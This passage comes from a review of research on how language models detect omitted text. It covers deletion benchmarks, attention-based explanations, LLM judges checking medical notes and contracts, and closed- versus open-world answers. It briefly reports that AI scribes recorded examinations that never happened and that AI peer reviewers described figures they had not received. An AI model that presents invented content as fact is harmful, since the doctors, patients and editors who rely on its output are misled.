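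### Insertions are easier to find

AbsenceBench reverses the popular *needle in a haystack* test, in which an examiner hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. By 2025 the best models could do this in texts of millions of tokens. Even Mixtral scored perfectly on texts as long as an AbsenceBench item.

But the usual needle test has only one needle, so Fu and colleagues built a version closer to their deletion test. They inserted lines into the copy as often as they had deleted them, and asked three models which lines were extra. The results are again F1 scores in percent.

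| Model | Code, deletions | Code, insertions | Poems, deletions | Poems, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 97.1 | 73.5 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.3 | 92.1 | 30.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 86.2 | 32.8 | 99.5 |

On average, the models scored 57 points higher on insertions than on deletions. But the inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt included this information. Such lines are easy to spot in a list of code changes, so the models could have found them without comparing the versions.

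A later study, *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), removes part of this problem. The researchers inserted invented text of the same type into legal contracts, code changes and school mathematics problems, such as contract clauses into contracts, and their prompt gave no hint about the topic. Insertions were still easier to find than deletions, and the three models they studied most closely found nearly all the insertions in code changes. An invented clause may still look out of place in a real contract. A fairer comparison would use the same two texts for both tasks, with the longer one as the original in the deletion task and the shorter one as the original in the insertion task.

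The difference also appears with very short inputs, where document length can't explain it. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model reviewed an answer key that should have contained every word from a 15-word list that satisfied a certain rule. The model could see the whole list. It caught words that did not belong in the key at a rate 28 percentage points above its false alarm rate. For missing words, the margin was 4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

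Fu and colleagues conclude that models fail for completely different reasons than humans do. This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not give people the test. People also learn more easily from what is present than from what is absent, which is known as the feature-positive effect. A person with both versions and plenty of time would presumably do well at this task, but might also find insertions easier to spot than deletions.

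### Attention and the missing line

The paper's explanation for the difficulty concerns the way models are built. Most language models are *transformers*, a design that relies on a mechanism called *attention*. Attention allows a model to use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The *query* encodes what information would be useful at this point, the *key* encodes what kind of information the token carries, and the *value* encodes the information itself. The model compares the current token's query, q, with the key of each available token. Leaving out a scaling constant, token i receives the weight

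weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

where q · kᵢ is a number that is larger the better the query matches the key of token i, and the sum runs over all the available tokens. The weights add up to 1. The model then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, so tokens whose keys match the query well contribute most.

Attention suits the needle test because the needle's tokens have keys that a query can match. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys there and adds nothing to the attention sum. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that models struggle with deletions because a deleted line leaves no position in the copy to attend to.

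To test this, they marked each missing line in the copy with either the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The phrase worked better. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, across all three kinds of document.

| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
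| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

The better marker raised scores by an average of about 18 percentage points, a relative gain of 42%. Claude's score on code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%.

The hypothesis predicts this, but so do other explanations. The marker gives the model a position to attend to, but it also reveals how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to find the line before the marker in the original and copy the line that follows it. That would help any reader, including a person, whatever made the unmarked task hard. The experiment would separate the explanations better if the copy also had markers where nothing was missing, because these would provide positions to attend to without revealing the answer.

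Even with markers, scores are well below 100%. On code changes, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick reached only 46.8% with the better marker, so something other than the lack of a position must cause many of their errors. Fu and colleagues say only that the lack of a position is "at least one aspect of this problem".

There is also the theoretical objection that the deleted line does have keys in the original, which the model receives too. The model could in principle go through the original and check whether each line has a match in the copy. This is more work than finding a needle, but the attention formula doesn't rule it out.

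The order of the two texts might also matter. These models normally attend only to earlier tokens. When the model processes an inserted line, it has already processed the original and can immediately detect that the line has no match. When it processes a line of the original that is missing from the copy, it can't yet detect the deletion because it hasn't reached the copy. If this makes deletions harder to find, they should become easier when the copy comes first. Fu and colleagues did not test this, but in one experiment they moved the instructions from before the two texts to after them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, while its score on code changes stayed almost the same. This suggests that, for poems at least, the model does some of the comparison while it processes the texts.

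Researchers can settle such questions only by examining what happens inside a model. For example, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested whether small models miscount repeated words because the repetition makes attention collapse onto a few positions. Measurements in five open models ruled this out, since attention was spread almost equally widely whether the model failed or succeeded. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues made such measurements for deletions.

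Attention can register some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives an example of what it calls an absence rule. A certain token normally activates a feature, which is a pattern of activity inside the model, but if the word "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from that token and suppresses the feature. An active feature therefore indicates that "twitter" is absent. This works because attention weights must add up to 1, so removing one token increases the weights of the others. But the model has learned this rule for one particular word, whereas in AbsenceBench any line might be missing. The example therefore refutes only the general claim that attention cannot represent absence.

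### Newer models

The scores in *AbsenceBench* cover models from 2025 and earlier, and the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists no later ones. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial update. It tested whether an AI agent could reproduce published benchmark results, with AbsenceBench as one of five test cases. The agent ran Claude 4 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the 3,278 items in the public dataset.

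With the original paper's prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on code changes. The first run scored only 71% across all items. The researchers raised this to 96% by splitting the work into smaller chunks, checking that the answers were complete and in order, and repeating some chunks. The high scores therefore reflect a carefully managed process, and a user who pastes two long documents into a chat may get worse results.

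Claude 4 Sonnet scored low on code changes because it listed many lines that were not missing. Its recall was 99.9%, so it found almost every deleted line, but its precision was only 28.8%. It listed 13 lines per item on average when fewer than 4 were missing. A programmer who used it to check a code change would rarely miss a deletion, but would have to discard more than two false warnings for every true one. With a more general prompt that did not direct the model to the changed lines of the diff, it listed 26 lines per item and its score fell to 23.4%.

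These results weaken the attention hypothesis. If transformers could not represent gaps, a later transformer should not score close to 100% on two of the three tasks. Anthropic has not published the details of Claude's design, but there is no sign that it has abandoned attention. The model did make errors on code changes, but few of them were the missed deletions that the hypothesis predicts.

Tong and colleagues report less progress. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all from late 2025, and describe deletion detection as still "far from ceiling". Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but usually didn't help Gemini. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and mostly different documents. Together they suggest that success still depends heavily on the model, the type of text and the test procedure. Neither study included a model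 released in 2026.

Tong and colleagues mainly studied damaged text, such as scanner output with spaces inside words. A moderate number of stray spaces made deletions harder to find in contracts and mathematics problems. In code changes, however, a regular pattern of extra spaces made deletions easier to find, and all three models scored higher as more words were split. Tong and colleagues think the spaces help by breaking up long names in code, such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword". The spaces did not mark where text was missing, so part of the difficulty with code must lie in matching the lines that are present.

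### Why not use a program?

A short computer program can solve every item in AbsenceBench. It starts at the first line of both the original and the copy. If the two lines match, it moves to the next line in both. If they differ, it reports the original's line as missing and moves forward only in the original. For the number sequence above, the program matches 117 with 117, finds 121 where the copy has 125, reports 121, and then matches everything else. It needs only one pass through the documents.

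Programmers have had tools for comparing two versions of a file for decades, and an agent that can run code can use them. A low score on AbsenceBench therefore doesn't imply that such an agent will overlook deleted lines. Running one of these tools is a better way to check a file for missing lines than asking a model to read both versions.

Fu and colleagues agree that a simple program could find the deletions. They chose simple deletions because the answers are unambiguous and easy to score automatically. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover subtler absences, such as a missing step in an argument or missing evidence for a claim, and they regard passing it as a minimum requirement. They are unsure whether a model that fails can be trusted with more complex tasks of this kind, and they think a model that passes may still miss subtler gaps.

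The second half of this seems better supported than the first. A model might fail to match hundreds of lines exactly and still notice that an argument lacks a step, because the two tasks have little in common. AbsenceBench does not test whether scores on one predict scores on the other.

Comparison programs are also less useful when the copy has been reworded. Suppose a lease allows the tenant to leave with 30 days' notice "provided that all rent has been paid", and the edited version says only that the tenant can leave with 30 days' notice. A comparison program will flag the sentence as changed, but it will also flag every harmless rewording, so someone still has to read the flagged sentences and notice that one has lost a condition. This problem is likely to be common, since the Claude 4.6 models damaged documents mostly by altering content.

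An agent also has to run the comparison in the first place. The prompts in AbsenceBench state that lines may be missing, but a person who gives an agent an edited lease may not suspect that anything has been deleted.

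## Finding omissions with no copy to compare

An *omission* is something a text should contain but does not. Most texts that need checking have no complete version to compare them with, so someone reviewing meeting minutes or a draft contract has to work out what the text should contain.

The most detailed test of language models on this task concerns medical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor signs. As a further check, an LLM judge can read the transcript and the note and flag problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges notice omissions.

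### What scribes get wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes for *One note in three*, a companion census of scribe errors. The consultations were acted, simulated or invented, with no real patients, and the scribes produced 565 notes. One model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. Of the 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

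Omissions made up 23.1% of these errors, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The strictness of the review could explain the difference. On a sample of the candidates, the reviewing model upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The census used the strict instruction, and only 6.1% of suspected omissions survived review, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications, so it probably undercounts omissions. The errors it does count seem to be real, since an independent clinician agreed with all 12 of the verified errors in a sample.

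### Removing one fact from a note

A test of omission detection needs notes known to lack a particular fact. Two public collections pair consultations with notes by clinicians, but these notes are unreliable as reference answers. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of the notes, and all of them differed from their transcripts in ways that could affect care. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

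The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and corrected the note to match it. In a separate check on 27 consultations, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the consultations' writers had written down.

They then made one change to each repaired note. Omissions were hard to make because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every mention of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, usually because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

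The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and its intact version. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. The main results leave out five omission pairs because a program for improving prompts had used their consultations. Of the remaining 293 omissions, 150 remove the fact entirely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

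### Comparing twins and flagging single notes

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the results combined. The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, to reflect the cost and time limits of checks in real products.

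The first measure is *paired discrimination*, which compares the judge's results for the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

When the judge scored faithfulness and completeness once, it gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

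The second measure is how often the judge flags a single note. The last two columns of the table give its detection rate for omissions and its false alarm rate on intact notes.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
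| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was much better at recognising added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) than omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Asking the judge about completeness as well as faithfulness helped little, even though a judge asked only about faithfulness can be expected to miss omissions.

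Detecting an omission in a single note is harder than comparing the note with an intact copy, because notes differ in many ways besides the omission. Suppose a judge scores one note 9 when intact and 8 with a fact missing, and another 7 when intact and 6 with a fact missing. It has ordered both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to pass the intact note that scored 7 also passes the flawed note that scored 8. In real use there is no intact copy, so a judge's ability to tell paired notes apart is only an upper limit on how useful it can be. None of the eight designs could reliably tell notes with omissions from intact ones at a false alarm rate of 10% or less.

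This second result depends on the model. Fox and colleagues also tried two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning they could not switch off completely. The gap between added content and omissions remained (0.961 against 0.683 for the better design), but the judge flagged 19.9% of the omissions and only 2.1% of the intact notes.

### What failed to help

The table shows the effects of the first three remedies: asking about completeness, using scores instead of yes/no answers, and asking eight times. Each raised paired discrimination slightly, but mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes of both kinds.

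Changing the wording achieved little more. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its own product, was told that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while telling the judge to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings.

The researchers also used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has another model revise it based on the mistakes, and keeps the revisions that score higher. In the most careful of three attempts, the best revised prompt for a whole-note judge raised paired discrimination by 7.3 points on the 20 consultations used to choose it. On 47 new consultations, the gain was 0.4 points, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the original prompt.

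However, the judge ran every candidate prompt without reasoning. The winning prompt from the first attempt required the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which is hard to do without writing anything down. The search may therefore have rejected good instructions because the judge couldn't write out the steps.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

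Fox and colleagues had more success when they gave the judge specific facts to look for. Their pipeline splits the work into several steps. One of the test notes left out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin that the patient had mentioned.

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation, with a supporting quotation for each. The allergy is on the list.
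2. A second model removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or not worth recording, and grades the rest by importance. It grades the allergy as critical, because a doctor who doesn't know about it might prescribe the drug.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the grades. For each fact, it answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. For the allergy, it answers "not at all".
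4. A model searches the note again for the facts marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the passage that contains it, and there is no such passage for the allergy.
5. A program flags the note because a critical fact is absent, and names the allergy.

The second method is the winning prompt from the first GEPA search, now with a large reasoning budget. The model receives the transcript and the note together in a single call. The instructions are to identify the important facts in the transcript, check whether the note contains them, and check each statement in the note against the transcript. A model that follows these instructions should find the allergy in the transcript, see that the note omits it, and lower the score. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. The model must also list omissions, but the flag depends only on the score, so a low score given for the wrong reason still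 counts as a detection.

The table compares both methods with the best whole-note judge and with a simpler recipe that also checks a list of facts.

| Method | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
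| Evolved prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Simple fact-coverage recipe | 0.712 | 0.809 | 99.0% | 98.7% | $0.030 |

Both methods still missed most omissions, but they did better on critical ones. The pipeline flagged 39.7% of those and the evolved prompt 58.9%. The evolved prompt's price covers one run, but its detection rate comes from a majority vote of three, which costs closer to $0.14. Single runs flagged slightly more omissions (39–41%) but also wrongly flagged up to 9.8% of intact notes.

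The pipeline's last step, which turns the judge's answers into a decision to flag a note, greatly affects how many omissions it catches. The coverage score is the proportion of about 38 facts that a note contains, so one missing fact barely changes it. The score averaged 0.953 for intact notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. A threshold on this score caught 7.6% of 131 omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same answers from the judge, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

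The pipeline and the researchers' method for building the benchmark both start by listing facts from the transcript, which could give the pipeline an unfair advantage. Fox and colleagues reply that the simpler recipe, with different prompts and a different model making the list, did equally well on pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. But the physician is one of the study's authors, and the authors' company, Composo, sells evaluation tools. The researchers have published the note pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers on the pairs, so others can check these results.

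Results on real scribe notes are less encouraging. On 261 notes from the census, the pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 with a verified omission (51.7%), but also 22.4% of those with no verified error. The evolved prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be genuine omissions that the strict census did not count. With a lower threshold, the evolved prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others, so anyone who uses it has to set the threshold on their own notes. A rough comparison of wording suggests that in 34 of the 45 notes with omissions that the pipeline flagged, its warning named the omission the census had found.

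### How much is due to reasoning?

The whole-note judges ran without reasoning and the evolved prompt ran with it, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Fox and colleagues therefore tested several prompts with a large reasoning budget on 131 of the omissions. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.670 for the plain prompt about faithfulness and completeness, and from 0.546 to 0.669 for the evolved prompt, which was therefore no better than the plain one. The score hardly changed for a detailed prompt that the researchers had written by hand.

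Reasoning may therefore explain much of the evolved prompt's success. The evolved prompt's remaining advantage is that it gave nearly all intact notes exactly 10, which makes a simple threshold possible. Nobody tested whether the plain prompt would do the same with GPT-5.4 and more reasoning, but it did with Gemini. Flagging every Gemini score below 10 caught 44.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate of 9.6%, even though the plain prompt didn't tell the model to list facts first.

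The evidence for separate checks is stronger in the pipeline, where a list of facts helps the judge, but the judge also has to give an answer for every item on it. When the plain judge received the pipeline's list but gave one overall score, its paired discrimination was 0.634 without reasoning and 0.699 with a large reasoning budget. A simpler version of the pipeline, which made the judge answer separately for each fact, reached 0.786 without reasoning.

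More reasoning did not close the gap between detecting omissions and detecting added content, because the judges got better at both. The simple fact-coverage recipe is better at detecting omissions than additions. It lists about 62 facts from the transcript and measures how many the note contains, and an invented fact doesn't lower this number. As designed, the recipe is useless for flagging notes, because almost no real note contains every listed fact. With a threshold chosen afterwards, it caught 20.9% of omissions at a false alarm rate of 10%. Like the recipe, the pipeline is weak at detecting invented content, so a user would need a faithfulness judge as well.

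### Facts that survive elsewhere

Neither method could handle omissions where the fact remained in the note as a restatement. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with such omissions. The evolved prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), barely above its false alarm rate on intact notes. A larger reasoning budget made no difference.

Whether these notes are deficient is debatable. If the treatment plan still mentions the allergy, a judge that finds it there is arguably right to pass the note. Fox and colleagues answer that in 55 of 61 cases the surviving mention was under a different heading from the one removed, so a reader who looks only in the usual place will miss it. Misplacing a fact is a real fault, but a lesser one than omitting it. Without these 57 cases, the detection rates rise to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the evolved prompt. The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately,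 but they have not tried this.

### How physicians compare

Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on their notes, but they cite a study by Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same proportion of the factual errors. If this holds more widely, physicians miss many mistakes of both kinds but, unlike the judges, are not notably worse at catching omissions than factual errors.

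The detection rates look similar to those of the two better methods, but the tasks differed, and the physicians did not have the source document to compare. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. In a third, radiologists found 42% to 92% of missing words in reports, an easier task because the sentence often shows that a word is missing. None of these studies tested facts that remain in the text as a restatement.

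### When there is no source for the list

A transcript determines which facts a note could contain, but many texts have no such source. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important, and compared the results with clinicians' judgements. Spotting such omissions requires knowing what a good answer would include.

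The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges saved them almost no work. Worked examples and more detailed criteria made the judges flag more answers but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

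Checklists did not solve the problem either. On one set of questions, a model wrote a checklist for each question and the judge checked the answer against it. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, about chance, and GPT-5 Mini called nearly every answer incomplete. On the other set, checklists written by clinicians gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result because the "correct" labels came from a model that had used the same checklists. Checking a list item by item is not enough if the list contains the wrong items.

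Even when a model judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician said the answer should have advised a pregnant woman to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the model cited a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Adding that warning would not have fixed the problem the clinician saw.

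The same difficulty may explain why the models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* noticed wrong words in an answer key much more often than missing ones. A reviewer can question an answer that is on the key, but has to think of a missing answer to notice its absence, so checking that a key is complete is almost the same task as writing it.

Omissions are much easier to find when a precise rule defines what should be included. Models asked to list all the words that satisfied a rule left many out, but they could write a nearly perfect program to select them. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 also listed the words almost as well as it judged them one by one. Neither writing a program nor reasoning works reliably when the standard is described in ordinary language. For example, reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 write tests that accept all correct solutions to a programming task.

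### Contracts and peer review

Lawyers who check a contract for missing clauses often have no earlier draft, but they know what contracts of that kind usually contain. Models seem to have some of this knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct a hidden clause. For some contracts they could do so without the rest of the document, probably because the terms were standard in the industry. But the task identified the clause as missing, so the result does not show that the models would have noticed the omission themselves.

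There is less evidence about whether models notice omissions. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted omissions and four other kinds of flaw in contracts. One test asked four models to answer yes or no on whether a contract contained any discrepancy. In one of the two collections of contracts, they were right between a third and half of the time when the flaw was an omission, and they did about as badly with other flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a problem in 96% of the contracts that had lost information needed to understand them, but only half of its reports were correct. The models also had the original contract, which should have made the test easier than a real review. However, they are older and mostly small, and newer ones may do better.

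A lawyer could use the same procedure as the pipeline by listing the clauses a contract should contain and asking a model to find each one. This works only if the model is good at finding clauses that are there. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models wrongly answered that a contract had no related clause. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, never made this mistake, but Qwen3 8B without reasoning made it more than 30% of the time. Using Qwen3 8B this way would produce many false warnings about missing clauses.

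Reviewers of scientific papers face a similar task. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers failed to detect errors and gave inflated scores. They also described figures they had not received, like the shoppers who fill gaps in a product description with guesses. An editor who read such a review could not tell from it that the figures were missing.

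## Deciding whether "not listed" means "no"

A model that detects that information is missing still has to work out what the absence means. Suppose a customer's name is missing from a list of refunds. The right answer to "Did she get a refund?" is "no" if the list covers all refunds, and "unknown" if it covers only last month's.

### Closed and open worlds

Database designers have to settle this in advance. Under the *closed-world assumption*, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978, anything that a database neither states nor implies is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it is unknown. Suppose a company's training register has three entries:

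| Employee | Course completed |
|---|---|
| Ana | Fire safety |
| Ben | Fire safety |
| Ben | First aid |

The answers to some questions depend on the assumption.

| Question | Closed world | Open world | Closed for fire safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Ben completed first aid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has Ana completed first aid? | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has Cara completed fire safety? | No | Unknown | No |
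| How many people have completed first aid? | One | At least one | At least one |

The last column follows the *local closed-world assumption*, which treats a record as complete for only some kinds of fact. It would suit a company that runs its own fire safety course but lets employees learn first aid elsewhere.

These assumptions are all or nothing, but records vary in how complete they are. A register that lists 95% of completed courses fits neither. If there was a 50% chance that Ana had taken first aid, the missing entry lowers it to about 5%. Answering "unknown" would understate that evidence, but answering "no" would be wrong about one time in twenty.

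### The same list with different coverage

People rarely tell a language model whether "not listed" means "no", so it has to infer this from the description of the source. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called CROWN-QA, which keeps the question and the listed facts the same and changes only the coverage of the source. In the main example, the question is whether any paper at an invented conference, across all its tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same titles each time, and none contains the phrase.

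| Source of the titles | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Official index of the whole conference | No |
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| Official index of the main track | Unknown |

The main-track index is complete, but not for the question. If S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence, the answer is "no" only if

the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

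where ⊆ means "lies within". *Over-closure* is answering "no" when incomplete evidence supports only "unknown". *Under-closure* is answering "unknown" when complete evidence supports "no".

This rule is stricter than the odds rule. If someone searched for the phrase itself, and the search engine puts exact matches first, twenty results without the phrase are strong evidence that no such paper exists, but CROWN-QA would still count "no" as an error.

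The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of invented cases about academic records, grants, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference papers. One case in each pair has a complete source. The other case's source is partial in half of the pairs and complete for the wrong scope in the other half. A model that always gives the same answer gets half of the cases right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right.

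Min and colleagues tested three small or mid-sized models with seven prompts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model over-closed on incomplete evidence and under-closed on complete evidence.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over / under | Claude Haiku 4.5: over / under | Gemma-4-12B: over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
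| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, advice to abstain | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate, step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

With the plain prompt, all three models answered "certified negative" when the correct answer was "unknown" more often than they made the opposite mistake. Haiku got 47.6% of the pairs right, Qwen 42.8%, and Gemma 23.2%, which is slightly worse than random guessing. Some of these errors may have occurred because the prompt didn't define the two labels.

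How far a user can trust a "no" also depends on how often sources are complete. If one source in five were complete and the others were like the incomplete ones in the benchmark, 25% of Gemma's "no" answers to the plain prompt would be justified. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, 65% of Haiku's would be.

### When the wording only implies a partial list

Partial lists caused more over-closure than lists with the wrong scope, for every model and every prompt. Difficulty depended on how the text described the list's coverage. The next table shows the percentage of partial-list pairs that each model got right when it was given the rule and reasoned step by step.

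| How the text describes coverage | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ("this is the complete list") | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| In other words ("the official registry of all…") | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Only by the type of source | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| By mentioning a complete source that may not be the one shown | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

One pair of the third kind differs only in whether the titles come from "the master index" or "the highlights digest" of the conference proceedings. The models nearly always treated both as complete. Across the four main prompts (plain, rule, rule with step-by-step reasoning, and certificate), they correctly answered "no" for 82.4–100% of the complete sources of this kind, but "unknown" for only 0–27.9% of the partial ones. They did about as badly with "activity feed", "update bulletin" and "briefing summary" as with "highlights digest".

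These models can therefore apply the rule when the text makes the coverage clear, but they don't infer that a digest of highlights leaves papers out. The study has no human scores for comparison, and the correct answers come from how the researchers generated the cases. Some readers might be unsure whether an "update bulletin" is complete, but few would mistake a highlights digest for a full list.

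### Rules, reasoning and caution

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Asking Qwen to review its first answer reduced over-closure and increased under-closure even more, but the same request increased Gemma's over-closure.

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors instead of consistently removing them. This slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which raised the share of pairs that each model got right by 8 to 20 percentage points over the rule alone. But for Qwen and Haiku, the gains came mainly from complete lists and from partial lists described as partial. On partial lists that the models could recognise only by the type of source, reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen and 5.8 points for Haiku.

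The "certificate" prompts help locate the problem. They ask the model to write down the scope of the question, then what the evidence covers and whether that coverage is complete, and finally whether the evidence is complete for the question. In incorrect certificates, the first wrong entry was most often the description of what the evidence covers (45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's). The scope of the question was the first wrong entry in about a quarter of each model's errors. If a model has described a highlights digest as the full list, "no" is the logical conclusion. However, what the model wrote may not reflect how it reached its answer.

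### Real proceedings and drug labels

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real documents. In 266 sets of cases, the question is whether a phrase appears in the titles of two collections of conference papers. The model receives the full indexes of both collections, the full index of one, or a selection of titles from both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Model | Both indexes ("no") | One index ("unknown") | Selection ("unknown") |
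|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Qwen | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rule | Haiku | 99.2 | 32.7 | 3.0 |
| Rule | Gemma | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | Qwen | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | Haiku | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | Gemma | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |

With the rule alone, Qwen always answered "unknown" and Gemma almost always answered "no", so coverage had little effect on either model's answers. Reasoning largely fixed the errors on the missing collection but not those on the selection. Partial lists were at least as hard as lists with the wrong scope in every condition, as in the invented cases.

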